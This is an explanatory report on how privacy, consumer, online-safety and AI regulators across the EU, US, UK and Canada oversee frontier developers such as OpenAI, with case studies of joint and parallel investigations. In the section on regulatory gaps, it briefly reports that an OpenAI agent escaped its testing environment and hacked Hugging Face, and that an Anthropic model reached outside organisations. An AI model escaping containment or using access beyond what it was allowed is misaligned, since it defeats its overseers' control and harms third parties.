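# Coordinating Overlapping Regulators to Oversee a Single Frontier AI Developer

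## Which authorities oversee one frontier AI developer, and what can go wrong?

A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions or carry out tasks on a computer with little human help. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, is one example. No single authority oversees everything such a company does. A privacy regulator looks at the personal data in its training material, a consumer regulator at its marketing, an online-safety regulator at what its chatbot shows to children and, in a few places, a newer AI authority at the model itself. Because the company sells its product in many countries, most of these authorities have counterparts abroad with much the same job.

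Each authority can act only within its mandate, the task and powers that a law gives it. The mandate determines whose conduct the authority may examine, which harms it is meant to prevent, and which tools it may use, from requests for documents to fines and orders to take a product off the market. For example, a data protection authority that comes across a weakness in a model's defences against misuse can act on it only to the extent that personal data are at stake.

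Authorities supervise developers and enforce the rules that apply to them. Supervision is continuing oversight through reports, inspections and discussion, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. Enforcement is the investigation of a suspected breach, and it can end in an order or a penalty. One body often does both. The EU's AI Office, for example, is the part of the European Commission that oversees the makers of large AI models. It has mostly held technical discussions with companies since 2025 and expects to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance falls short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's guidance.

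### How mandates overlap

Two authorities overlap when both have power over the same conduct of the same company, often because different laws apply to it. For example, ChatGPT can remember what a user told it in earlier sessions and tailor its answers to fit. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that this should count as profiling under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Separately, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to offer users a recommendation option without profiling. A single memory setting can therefore concern both privacy and platform officials, who want different things from it.

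Overlap also arises when several countries have the same kind of law. OpenAI trained its models on text by people from all over the world, so the privacy regulators of Ireland, Britain and Canada can each ask what grounds it had for using their residents' data. The regulators may reach different conclusions even though their questions are nearly identical.

In a federal country, national regulators can overlap with state or provincial ones. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices nationally, while state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, police them under state law. Canada has both federal and provincial privacy commissioners. A national legislature can end such overlap by overriding state or provincial rules, as some bills in Congress would do to state AI laws. No legislature can override a foreign country's laws, so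 authorities in different countries have little choice but to cooperate or tolerate the overlap.

### Duplication, conflict, gaps and forum shopping

Overlap between regulators need not do harm, and a second regulator may catch what the first one missed. But it can cause a few recognisable kinds of problem.

Duplication occurs when several authorities do the same work or demand the same thing from a company. The EU's AI Act requires the maker of a very capable model to assess the model's large-scale risks, and the Digital Services Act requires a very large search engine to assess the large-scale risks of its service. If officials enforcing each law asked OpenAI for a separate study, with its own template and deadline, of how ChatGPT might manipulate voters, most of the second study would repeat the first.

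Authorities conflict when they impose requirements that a company cannot meet all at once, or that work against each other. Suppose an online-safety regulator presses a chatbot's maker to check users' ages and monitor conversations for signs of self-harm, while a privacy regulator presses the company to collect less user data and delete it sooner. A careful design might satisfy both, but the company has to guess how to balance their demands until the two regulators tell it.

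A gap is a risk that no authority covers, either because none has the power or because each relies on another to do so. Events in the summer of 2026 may have exposed one. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that a model from its rival Anthropic gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more, according to the same report, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) noted that lawyers contest whether the AI Act reaches these events at all. Under Article 2, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline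 Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. That wording leaves room for argument about whether the Act covers a model that causes damage during a company's own tests, perhaps before anyone can buy it.

The Commission does not seem to think this point prevents it from acting. In early December, the Chinese news outlet Yicai relayed an American report that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as soon as that month (*两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查*, 2026). Elsewhere the gap is often plainer. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

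Finally, a company is forum shopping when it arranges its affairs so that the authority it prefers oversees it. A developer would be forum shopping if it opened its European headquarters in a particular country because it expected a gentle privacy regulator there. Location alone doesn't prove that motive. For example, OpenAI runs its European business through an Irish company, but a company can have many reasons to be in Dublin.

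### Four ways to coordinate

Authorities that want to avoid these problems can use a few arrangements. In a joint investigation, several authorities gather evidence together in one inquiry, and may or may not decide the case together. A supervisory college is a standing group of the authorities that supervise one company, usually chaired by the company's home authority. An enforcement network is a standing arrangement for authorities to share information, allocate cases and act together across many companies. A lead authority runs a case or coordinates supervision on behalf of several authorities.

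Authorities can combine these forms. For instance, the EU's data protection authorities work as an enforcement network in which one authority leads each cross-border case. Authorities that use none of the four forms usually end up with parallel cases, which are separate proceedings over the same or related conduct, each with its own requests, timetable and outcome.

The terms "home" and "host" come from banking. A company's home authority is in the place where it is based, and its host authorities are in the other places where it operates. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so its home authorities are those of the US federal government and California. Within the EU, Ireland serves as its home for some purposes because OpenAI's European company is there.

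### Who has power over OpenAI

The table covers the authorities that matter most for a frontier developer as of December 2026. It leaves out many others, such as tax offices, copyright courts and the regulators of countries not named.

| Authority | Legal basis | Main powers over OpenAI | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (part of the European Commission) | AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | Demand information, evaluate models, order corrections; fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and more for prohibited practices | Enforcement powers apply since 2 August 2026; rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
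| National market surveillance authorities in the EU | AI Act | Supervise the AI systems that fall outside the AI Office's exclusive competence | Some rules apply; most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| European Commission, alongside Ireland's Media Commission | Digital Services Act | Demand data, examine risk assessments and audits; fine up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Basic duties apply; the extra duties for ChatGPT start in January 2027 |
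| EU data protection authorities, with Ireland's Data Protection Commission as lead | GDPR | Investigate, restrict or ban the use of personal data; fine up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | Applies since 2018 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Federal Trade Commission Act; competition law, which it shares with the Justice Department | Demand documents, sue over unfair or deceptive practices, obtain binding settlements; usually no fine for a first breach of the general ban | Applies |
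| US Department of Commerce | Export control law; voluntary testing agreements | Restrict the supply of technology abroad; test models with the developer's consent | Applies |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Receive incident reports and summaries of risk assessments; seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
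| New York's Department of Financial Services and attorney general | RAISE Act | Oversee safety disclosures and incident reports; seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| State attorneys general | State consumer protection law; charity law in California and Delaware | Demand documents, sue for penalties and changes to the product | Applies |
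| UK communications regulator, Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Demand information, order changes; fine up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher, for the services in scope | Main safety duties apply since 2025 |
| UK data protection regulator | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Investigate and give orders; fine up to 4% of worldwide turnover or £17.5 million, whichever is higher | Applies |
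| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Competition law; Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Decide by itself whether a company broke consumer law; fine up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Consumer powers apply since April 2025 |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Federal private-sector privacy law (PIPEDA) | Investigate, publish findings, recommend changes, go to the Federal Court; no power to fine | Applies |
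| Privacy commissioners of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia | Provincial privacy laws | Give binding orders; in Quebec, also impose large penalties | Applies |

Legislators wrote only three of these laws with frontier models in mind: the AI Act, the Californian act and New York's RAISE Act. The other authorities apply general laws on privacy, fair trading, online safety or exports to whichever parts of OpenAI's business those laws cover. Both state laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Their penalties are small by European standards. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while the AI Act's maximum for a large company is €15 million or more, depending on its turnover.

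Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier models, and the FTC can act against a dangerous model only if it finds an unfair or deceptive practice. But the federal government can act quickly and bluntly through export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. At the state level, several attorneys general are suing OpenAI over harm to users. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also oversee the charitable foundation that controls OpenAI, which gives them a say in the company's governance that no foreign authority has.

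Technical knowledge and legal power often belong to different agencies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute both test models for dangerous abilities, but they rely on voluntary agreements with developers, and neither can order OpenAI to change anything. Ofcom and the privacy regulators can give orders, but they don't specialize in testing for dangerous abilities.

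### What the AI Office alone may do

Of these bodies, the AI Office comes closest to a dedicated regulator for frontier developers. How far its power extends depends on the AI Act's distinction between models and systems. A model is the trained network itself, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, and a system is a product that someone builds on a model, such as ChatGPT.

For general-purpose models, the Commission alone enforces the rules, through the AI Office. Duties for the makers of these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) lists requests for documents, access to models for evaluation, corrective measures and fines as the Commission's tools. The Office can also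 commission independent evaluations that extend to a model's source code, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts its powers among the furthest-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

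Authorities' responsibilities could overlap for AI systems, because the AI Act by default leaves these to a market surveillance authority in each member state, which checks whether products on sale obey the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 75 of the Act to make the AI Office the only body that may supervise and enforce the Act for two groups of systems. The first group is systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, or from another provider in the same corporate group. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, dates the Office's exclusive powers to 2 August.

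Without the extension to corporate groups, a developer could move oversight of its chatbot from Brussels to the national authorities by training the model in one subsidiary and selling the chatbot through another.

National authorities keep four kinds of system, even where one company makes both the model and the system:

- systems related to products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys;
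- systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide, where the Act assigns them to a specialised supervisor;
- systems for use in the administration of justice.

The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model underneath. If a recruitment firm builds a tool for ranking job applicants on an OpenAI model, the national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If OpenAI itself sold a safety control for power grids, a national authority would supervise it. National authorities also supervise companies that only use ChatGPT in their own business. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees any AI system that the EU's own institutions use.

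The wording of the four exceptions may matter for OpenAI. They apply only to systems whose maker also made the underlying model. Read literally, they do not apply to a system that is part of a very large search engine, and ChatGPT has been such a search engine since the end of August.

The AI Office's exclusive competence means that national authorities cannot decide to open a case, but they can prompt one and help with it. Under the same amending law, an authority with good reason to suspect that OpenAI has broken the AI Act can ask the Office to investigate. The Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it will not. It sends a copy of each request for information to the authority of the country where the company or its representative is based, and informs that authority before an inspection. It must also warn the national authority concerned before it restricts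 or withdraws a system on that country's market. It may appoint investigators from national authorities that agree to this, which provides a legal basis for mixed inspection teams.

Exclusive authority under the AI Act covers only the obligations in that Act. The authorities that already enforce the GDPR, consumer law, competition law and the Digital Services Act continue to do so. The European Parliament and Council made this explicit for bodies that protect fundamental rights, including those that enforce equality law. These bodies can obtain AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, and they keep any power they have to demand information from the company directly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission and the AI Office can therefore investigate the same ChatGPT feature at the same time.

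The amending law restricts information sharing even within the Commission. The AI Office may use what it collects under its powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. Under the recitals, the law's explanatory preamble, officials may carry information between AI Act cases and Digital Services Act cases only if the company agrees. In the same passage, legislators told authorities to exchange views regularly and to take account of one another's fines, so that a company does not pay twice for one wrong. Commission officials interested in the same chatbot must therefore coordinate, but they cannot pool their evidence without OpenAI's consent. The rule protects companies against speculative searches for evidence, which are a real concern, but it also means that the safe way for an official to get a document a colleague already holds is to request it from the company again.

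The AI Act's staggered start dates further complicate oversight. Rules on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026. A ban on systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children, followed on 2 December. The main rules for high-risk uses will not apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* attributes these dates to the need to have technical standards ready. Until then, the AI Office and the national authorities share responsibility for many of these systems, but only some of the rules they are meant to enforce apply.

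### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It was the first generative AI service to enter the law's strictest tier, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI counts only users of ChatGPT's search function towards this. That count passed the threshold long ago, and it averaged 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

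The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* states that the extra duties apply from January 2027, four months after the Commission notified OpenAI. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to elections, public security, fundamental rights, children and users' mental well-being, among other things. It must also undergo a yearly independent audit, give approved researchers access to data and publish a register of the advertisements it shows.

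The search engine label fits ChatGPT awkwardly. Under the legal definition, which Pinsent Masons quotes, a search engine takes a query on any subject and can in principle search the whole web for an answer. ChatGPT automatically selects which queries need a web search, and many conversations involve no search. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cited an estimate that it searched for about 46% of queries. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and OpenAI did not contest the description, according to Olaizola Rosenblat.

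It is unclear whether the new duties also cover ChatGPT's conversational side. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, drew on Politico's reporting to explain that the duties should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for. The second conversation is surely the riskier one for an election. MLex reported that a cross-party group of Members of the European Parliament had already raised the problem in February 2026, asking the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or separate ones, and whether separating them would leave gaps.

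The Commission chose only the search label, perhaps because it was easier to defend than the other option, "very large online platform", which covers social networks and marketplaces. Stan explained that platform law shields a company from liability for what its users upload, so calling ChatGPT a platform would suggest that its answers are somebody else's content, when OpenAI's own model writes them. Lorente and Gardhouse had argued for both labels. ChatGPT stores what users type and lets them share custom versions of the chatbot, as a platform might, so they thought OpenAI should assess both sorts of risk.

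Whether the risk-assessment duty covers ChatGPT's chat function depends on how one reads Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, which requires a designated service to assess risks from its design and its "related systems". In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) saw a case for treating the chat function as a related system, and noted that the designation decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They also noted that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. Their reading seems to fit the text better, since the same model writes the answer whether or not it has searched first. But the Commission has yet to test that reading, and OpenAI has good reason to prefer a narrower one.

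Even the duties that clearly apply are written for a different kind of product. The rule on recommendations without profiling is written for ranked lists of items, whereas ChatGPT composes a single answer. Users who switch off its memory still reveal a great deal in a single session, and this shapes later replies. The advertising register raises a similar difficulty, as Olaizola Rosenblat showed. OpenAI began showing advertisements in 31 markets a week before the designation. The law requires it to disclose when advertisements are targeted at a group of people, but advertisers describe the conversations in which they want to appear, and OpenAI could argue that this is not such targeting.

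The designation also changes the order in which officials examine ChatGPT. The European Parliament and Council decided that an AI system that is itself a very large search engine should first be examined through the risk assessment and audit required by the Digital Services Act. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Officials enforcing the Digital Services Act may ask the AI Office for its opinion, but they don't have to. The first structured review of ChatGPT's risks as a product will therefore happen under the Digital Services Act's rules for search engines, while OpenAI's lawyers and the Commission may still be arguing over whether those rules cover the chat.

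## What happens when several regulators investigate one company together?

In spring 2023, four Canadian privacy regulators began jointly investigating ChatGPT. The investigation took three years. The regulators agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether OpenAI had fixed the problems.

### From the first agreement to the decision

Regulators who want to investigate together first need a legal power to cooperate, because most of them must keep a company's documents confidential. Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA, lets the federal commissioner share information with provincial counterparts and make agreements with them about complaints of mutual interest. Regulators in different countries often also sign a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on cooperation that is usually not legally binding. Even then, the law may stop them from sending some evidence abroad.

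The regulators then agree on which products, period and questions the investigation will cover. Each normally opens its own case under its own law, so a joint investigation is several coordinated cases. A court can therefore later overturn one regulator's decision while the others remain in force.

Once regulators open a joint investigation, they can work as a single team. They send the company one list of questions, interview its staff together and divide the technical tests among themselves. They write one account of the facts, usually in provisional findings that the company can dispute. Sometimes they also decide the case together, but more often each regulator applies its own law to those facts.

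### The Canadian investigation of OpenAI

Canada's federal privacy commissioner announced an investigation of OpenAI on 4 April 2023, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*. Someone had complained that the company collected and used their personal information without consent. In May the commissioner closed that complaint and opened a broader inquiry with the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The British Columbia office's *Newsroom* dates the announcement of the joint inquiry to 25 May. The four offices explained in their final report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), that they wanted to pool their expertise and spare themselves and OpenAI duplicate work.

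The regulators limited the inquiry to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They left out OpenAI's image and video generators and anything that other companies built on its models.

The evidence came mainly from OpenAI. Its lawyers sent long written submissions, and investigators interviewed several employees in San Francisco, by video and at the federal office in Gatineau. Between November 2023 and May 2024, the team also tested ChatGPT from a user's point of view in the federal office's laboratory. They opened accounts, checked how often ChatGPT warned of errors, exported their data and tried to find out whom it treated as a public figure. These tests let the investigators observe how the product behaved, but they relied heavily on OpenAI's descriptions and internal evaluations to learn what happened during training.

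OpenAI contested the offices' authority, arguing that Canadian law did not apply to anything it did before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 because it had no staff or premises in Canada. The offices replied that it had already been collecting Canadians' data to build the product. OpenAI also objected to the overlap itself, arguing that the federal and British Columbian commissioners could not both have jurisdiction over the same conduct because the province's privacy law does not apply where the federal one does. The commissioners answered that the two laws were designed to work together, and pointed out that British Columbia's Court of Appeal had recently confirmed the provincial office's jurisdiction in another joint investigation.

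### What the commissioners found

All four offices accepted that developing a chatbot was a legitimate purpose, but they found that OpenAI had gathered far more personal information than it needed. More than 99% of the data for pre-training, when a model learns the general patterns of language, came from publicly accessible web sources, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). These sources included social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health, politics and children.

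OpenAI maintained that it had implied consent to use this material. The federal, British Columbian and Alberta offices disagreed, because much of the information was sensitive and the people who posted it could hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on it. The three offices also held that OpenAI should have obtained users' express consent before training on their chats. Quebec's commission, whose law is structured differently, found that OpenAI had informed account holders and app users well enough, but not people who used the free web version. It also wanted the default settings to keep chats out of training.

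The regulators also found that before launching ChatGPT, OpenAI had tested its models on subjects such as mathematics and history but had not assessed how accurate they were about individual people. It had no final policy on how long to keep personal information. A person with a common name who asked what the training data contained about them might learn only that the name appeared there. OpenAI could not remove a person's details from a trained model, so it blocked them from ChatGPT's answers and filtered them out of future training.

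The offices sent OpenAI these findings in a preliminary report, with recommendations, and then negotiated. OpenAI had meanwhile built a tool that detects and masks personal information in training data. It went on to make further commitments:

- on publication, 6 May 2026: a blog post for Canadians about its privacy practices, which it would promote in the Canadian media;
- within three months, by 6 August: a fuller explanation of its training sources, and a notice to people using ChatGPT without an account that it may train on their chats and that they should not share sensitive information;
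- within six months, by 6 November: data exports that are easier to read, information on how to challenge them, and a report confirming that it keeps retired training datasets out of active development;
- also by 6 November: a test of a safeguard that makes its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives;
- every quarter until it has met all of these: a report to the offices, with evidence.

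The commitments fell short of the offices' original recommendations. The offices had recommended, for example, that OpenAI stop collecting training data from sources with significant personal information, such as social media and forums, and that it display a permanent warning about sensitive information in ChatGPT. OpenAI instead committed to a filter and to a notice for people who are not signed in. The offices acknowledged that the commitments differed in many respects from their recommendations, and judged the commitments by whether they met the same aims.

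### One set of facts, different outcomes

In the table, "well-founded" means that an office found a breach of the law it enforces. "Conditionally resolved" means that the office expects the company's measures to fix the breach once they are in place.

| Authority | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal commissioner | Well-founded and conditionally resolved | The filter, the new notices and the retirement of the old models reduce the remaining risk enough |
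| British Columbia | Well-founded and unresolved | OpenAI has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent for scraped data |
| Alberta | Well-founded and unresolved | Same as British Columbia |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention; no finding on openness and accuracy | OpenAI must tell people more about training and retention, and change its default settings |

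The split came mostly from the rules on consent. Federal law allows implied consent if the information is not sensitive and people would reasonably expect its use. The federal commissioner thought OpenAI's new measures made implied consent possible. British Columbia and Alberta have no equivalent rule, as the Canadian law professor Teresa Scassa explained. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* (2026), she wrote that implied consent in this case "moves closer to fantasy", though she blamed outdated law more than the commissioner. She considered the result a setback for harmonisation, which earlier joint investigations had served quite well.

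One smaller difference is that British Columbia's accuracy rule is narrower than the federal one, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted. It covers ChatGPT's mistakes about a person only if someone uses them in a decision affecting that person or if OpenAI discloses them to another organisation.

Although British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI could not comply with the law, they did not order it to withdraw ChatGPT or retrain its models. They joined the other two offices in making recommendations and monitoring OpenAI's commitments. White reported in *Probe finds ChatGPT's model training violated Canada's federal, provincial privacy laws* that the regulators chose recommendations over penalties because OpenAI had cooperated. The federal commissioner had no such choice, since he cannot impose penalties. Quebec's commission can, and it kept open the option of further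 investigation and orders.

### What the three years cost

OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024, two months after the laboratory tests ended, and GPT-4 in April 2025. By the time the commissioners published their findings in May 2026, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.5, which they had not tested. They expected their findings to remain relevant to later models, provided the company developed them in a similar way.

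The delay weakened the remedies. The offices had recommended that OpenAI remove the effects of improperly collected information from its models, or show why it could not. That recommendation became largely pointless once the models were gone, especially since OpenAI said it had not built its current models on them.

It also meant that the federal conclusion relied on safeguards in newer models that the investigators had not examined directly. The offices seem to have differed in how far they would vouch for these safeguards. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* states as fact that OpenAI has retired the old models and trained the current ones with new protections. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) uses nearly the same text, but presents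 these statements as things that OpenAI "has indicated".

The passage of time even helped OpenAI's legal case. The federal commissioner treated the matter as conditionally resolved partly because the public had become more aware of how companies train AI models, which had changed people's reasonable expectations. A practice that was unexpected in 2022 had become less so by 2026, partly because ChatGPT had become famous.

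Still, OpenAI introduced its filter, a formal retention policy and other measures during the three-year investigation, so Canadians had some of the benefit before the report appeared. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the commissioners, because European regulators were pressing OpenAI on similar points.

OpenAI rejected the findings and insisted that it complied with the laws in most respects. A spokesperson was friendlier in public, describing "a collaborative process with the commissioners", according to paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026). In his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), federal commissioner Philippe Dufresne promised to keep monitoring the company and called for new privacy laws.

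Relations were worse in British Columbia's next case. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in the province. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations, but had not told the police. The provincial office opened an investigation and ordered OpenAI to produce documents. In October the company went to court. Holliday's *OpenAI asks court to quash B.C. privacy commissioner’s Tumbler Ridge investigation* (2026) described this as an attempt to end the whole inquiry, while The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) described it as a challenge to the document order. A mass shooting exposes OpenAI to far greater risks than its old training data does, and that alone might explain why the company responded differently this time. The case therefore doesn't establish that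 a company finds it easier to fight one provincial regulator than four regulators together.

### Clearview AI, 23andMe and the Boeing 737 MAX

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition search engine, which it sold to police forces. The British and Australian privacy regulators opened a joint investigation in July 2020. They gathered evidence together but decided separately. In October 2021 Australia's regulator ordered Clearview to stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it had. In May 2022 the British regulator issued a similar order and a fine of about £7.5 million.

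Clearview appealed both decisions. In Australia it withdrew its appeal in August 2023, so the order stood, but a year later the regulator announced that it would not spend further resources on pursuing the company. In Britain, a tribunal overturned the fine and the order in October 2023. It held that British data protection law did not cover the activities of Clearview's clients, which were all foreign law enforcement and security bodies. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back for a decision on the merits. More than five years after the investigation began, the British regulator was still arguing about whether it had been entitled to act. A joint record of facts doesn't help much in such disputes, because each court has to decide how far its own country's law extends.

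Canada's experience with Clearview was similar. The same four offices that later investigated OpenAI reported on Clearview in February 2021, and Clearview has since challenged them in three provinces. British Columbia's courts sided with the commissioner. Scassa recounted that an Alberta court accepted the commissioner's jurisdiction but struck down part of the province's rule on publicly available information because that part conflicted with freedom of expression. Lawsuits can therefore make the law differ between jurisdictions even after regulators have agreed on an interpretation.

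The investigation of 23andMe, a DNA-testing company, went more smoothly. In 2023 hackers used passwords stolen from other websites to reach the data of almost seven million of its customers. The British and Canadian privacy regulators announced a joint investigation in June 2024, and a year later they jointly published their finding that 23andMe's security had been inadequate. Britain's regulator fined the company £2.31 million, but Canada's had no power to fine it, even though the breach affected about twice as many Canadians as Britons. Working with a stronger partner can give a regulator better evidence and more publicity, but the partner's fine punishes only breaches of the partner's law. The British fine also came late, after 23andMe had filed for bankruptcy in March 2025.

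The Joint Authorities Technical Review examined how the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Other countries had largely relied on the FAA's judgement. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after an automated system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. In April 2019 the FAA invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of the EU, China, Brazil and Indonesia, to carry out the review.

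The reviewers made twelve recommendations in their October 2019 report. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and the reviewers found signs that some of those employees had come under undue pressure. Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as one complete system, and FAA staff knew too little about it to judge independently whether Boeing's safety work was adequate.

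The review could only recommend changes, and each authority decided for itself when the aircraft could fly again. The FAA allowed it in November 2020 and the EU in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Still, foreign regulators had seen in detail how the home authority reached its decision, so they could better judge how far to trust it.

This approach would be harder to apply to AI. No American authority certifies frontier models before release, so foreign experts would have no certification to review. They could review the tests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs, but only if the US government invited them, as the FAA did, and probably only if the developers agreed.

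### Savings and delays

A joint investigation saves some work. OpenAI explained its training methods to one team, and three provincial offices could use the federal laboratory. Nobody can reliably measure the savings, because no one ran four separate inquiries for comparison. The savings were mainly in gathering facts, since the offices still had to analyse four laws, defend their jurisdiction separately and, in Quebec's case, write additional recommendations.

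It is less clear whether cooperation also causes delay. The table also includes a joint investigation of TikTok by the same four Canadian offices.

| Case | Authorities | Period | Months to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities | April to October 2019 | 6 |
| Clearview AI (Canada) | Four Canadian privacy offices | February 2020 to February 2021 | 12 |
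| 23andMe | Britain and Canada | June 2024 to June 2025 | 12 |
| Clearview AI (Britain and Australia) | Britain and Australia | July 2020 to October 2021 (Australia) and May 2022 (Britain) | 15 and 22 |
| TikTok | Four Canadian privacy offices | February 2023 to September 2025 | 31 |
| OpenAI | Four Canadian privacy offices | May 2023 to May 2026 | 35 |

These are only a few well-known cases, but they don't suggest that adding participants slows an investigation. The largest group was the fastest, though it had no penalties to impose and no settlement to negotiate. The same four Canadian offices took one year to investigate Clearview and almost three to investigate OpenAI. The OpenAI inquiry covered seven broad questions about a new technology, while the 23andMe inquiry concerned a single data breach. The laboratory tests of ChatGPT ended within the first year, so most of the remaining time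 probably went to legal analysis and negotiations with OpenAI.

A regulator working alone might still have been quicker. Italy's privacy authority, which also began looking into ChatGPT in spring 2023, announced its decision in December 2024, well over a year before the Canadians. Joint publication may be part of the reason, since an office that finishes early has to wait for the others. In the Clearview case, Australia's regulator did not wait for Britain's and issued its order seven months sooner.

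## What happens when regulators pursue one company in separate cases?

Authorities concerned about the same conduct usually open parallel cases rather than investigate jointly. Two frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, faced such cases in 2026.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an American company founded by Elon Musk. In 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, where users can prompt Grok by mentioning its account in a post. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok this way to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cited an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

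Authorities could pursue two companies. X Internet Unlimited Company, based in Dublin, provides the social network in Europe, while xAI develops Grok and also offers it as a separate app.

| Authority | Case opened (2026) | Company examined | Legal basis | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | X | Online Safety Act 2023: duties on illegal content and on protecting children | Open; narrowed in October to illegal content and complaints |
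| California's attorney general | 14 January | xAI | State law on consumer protection and sexual images | No known outcome |
| European Commission | 26 January | X | Digital Services Act: duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks | Open |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | 3 February | X and xAI | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | No known outcome |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | 17 February (announced) | X | GDPR: lawful use of data, privacy by design, prior impact assessment | No known outcome |

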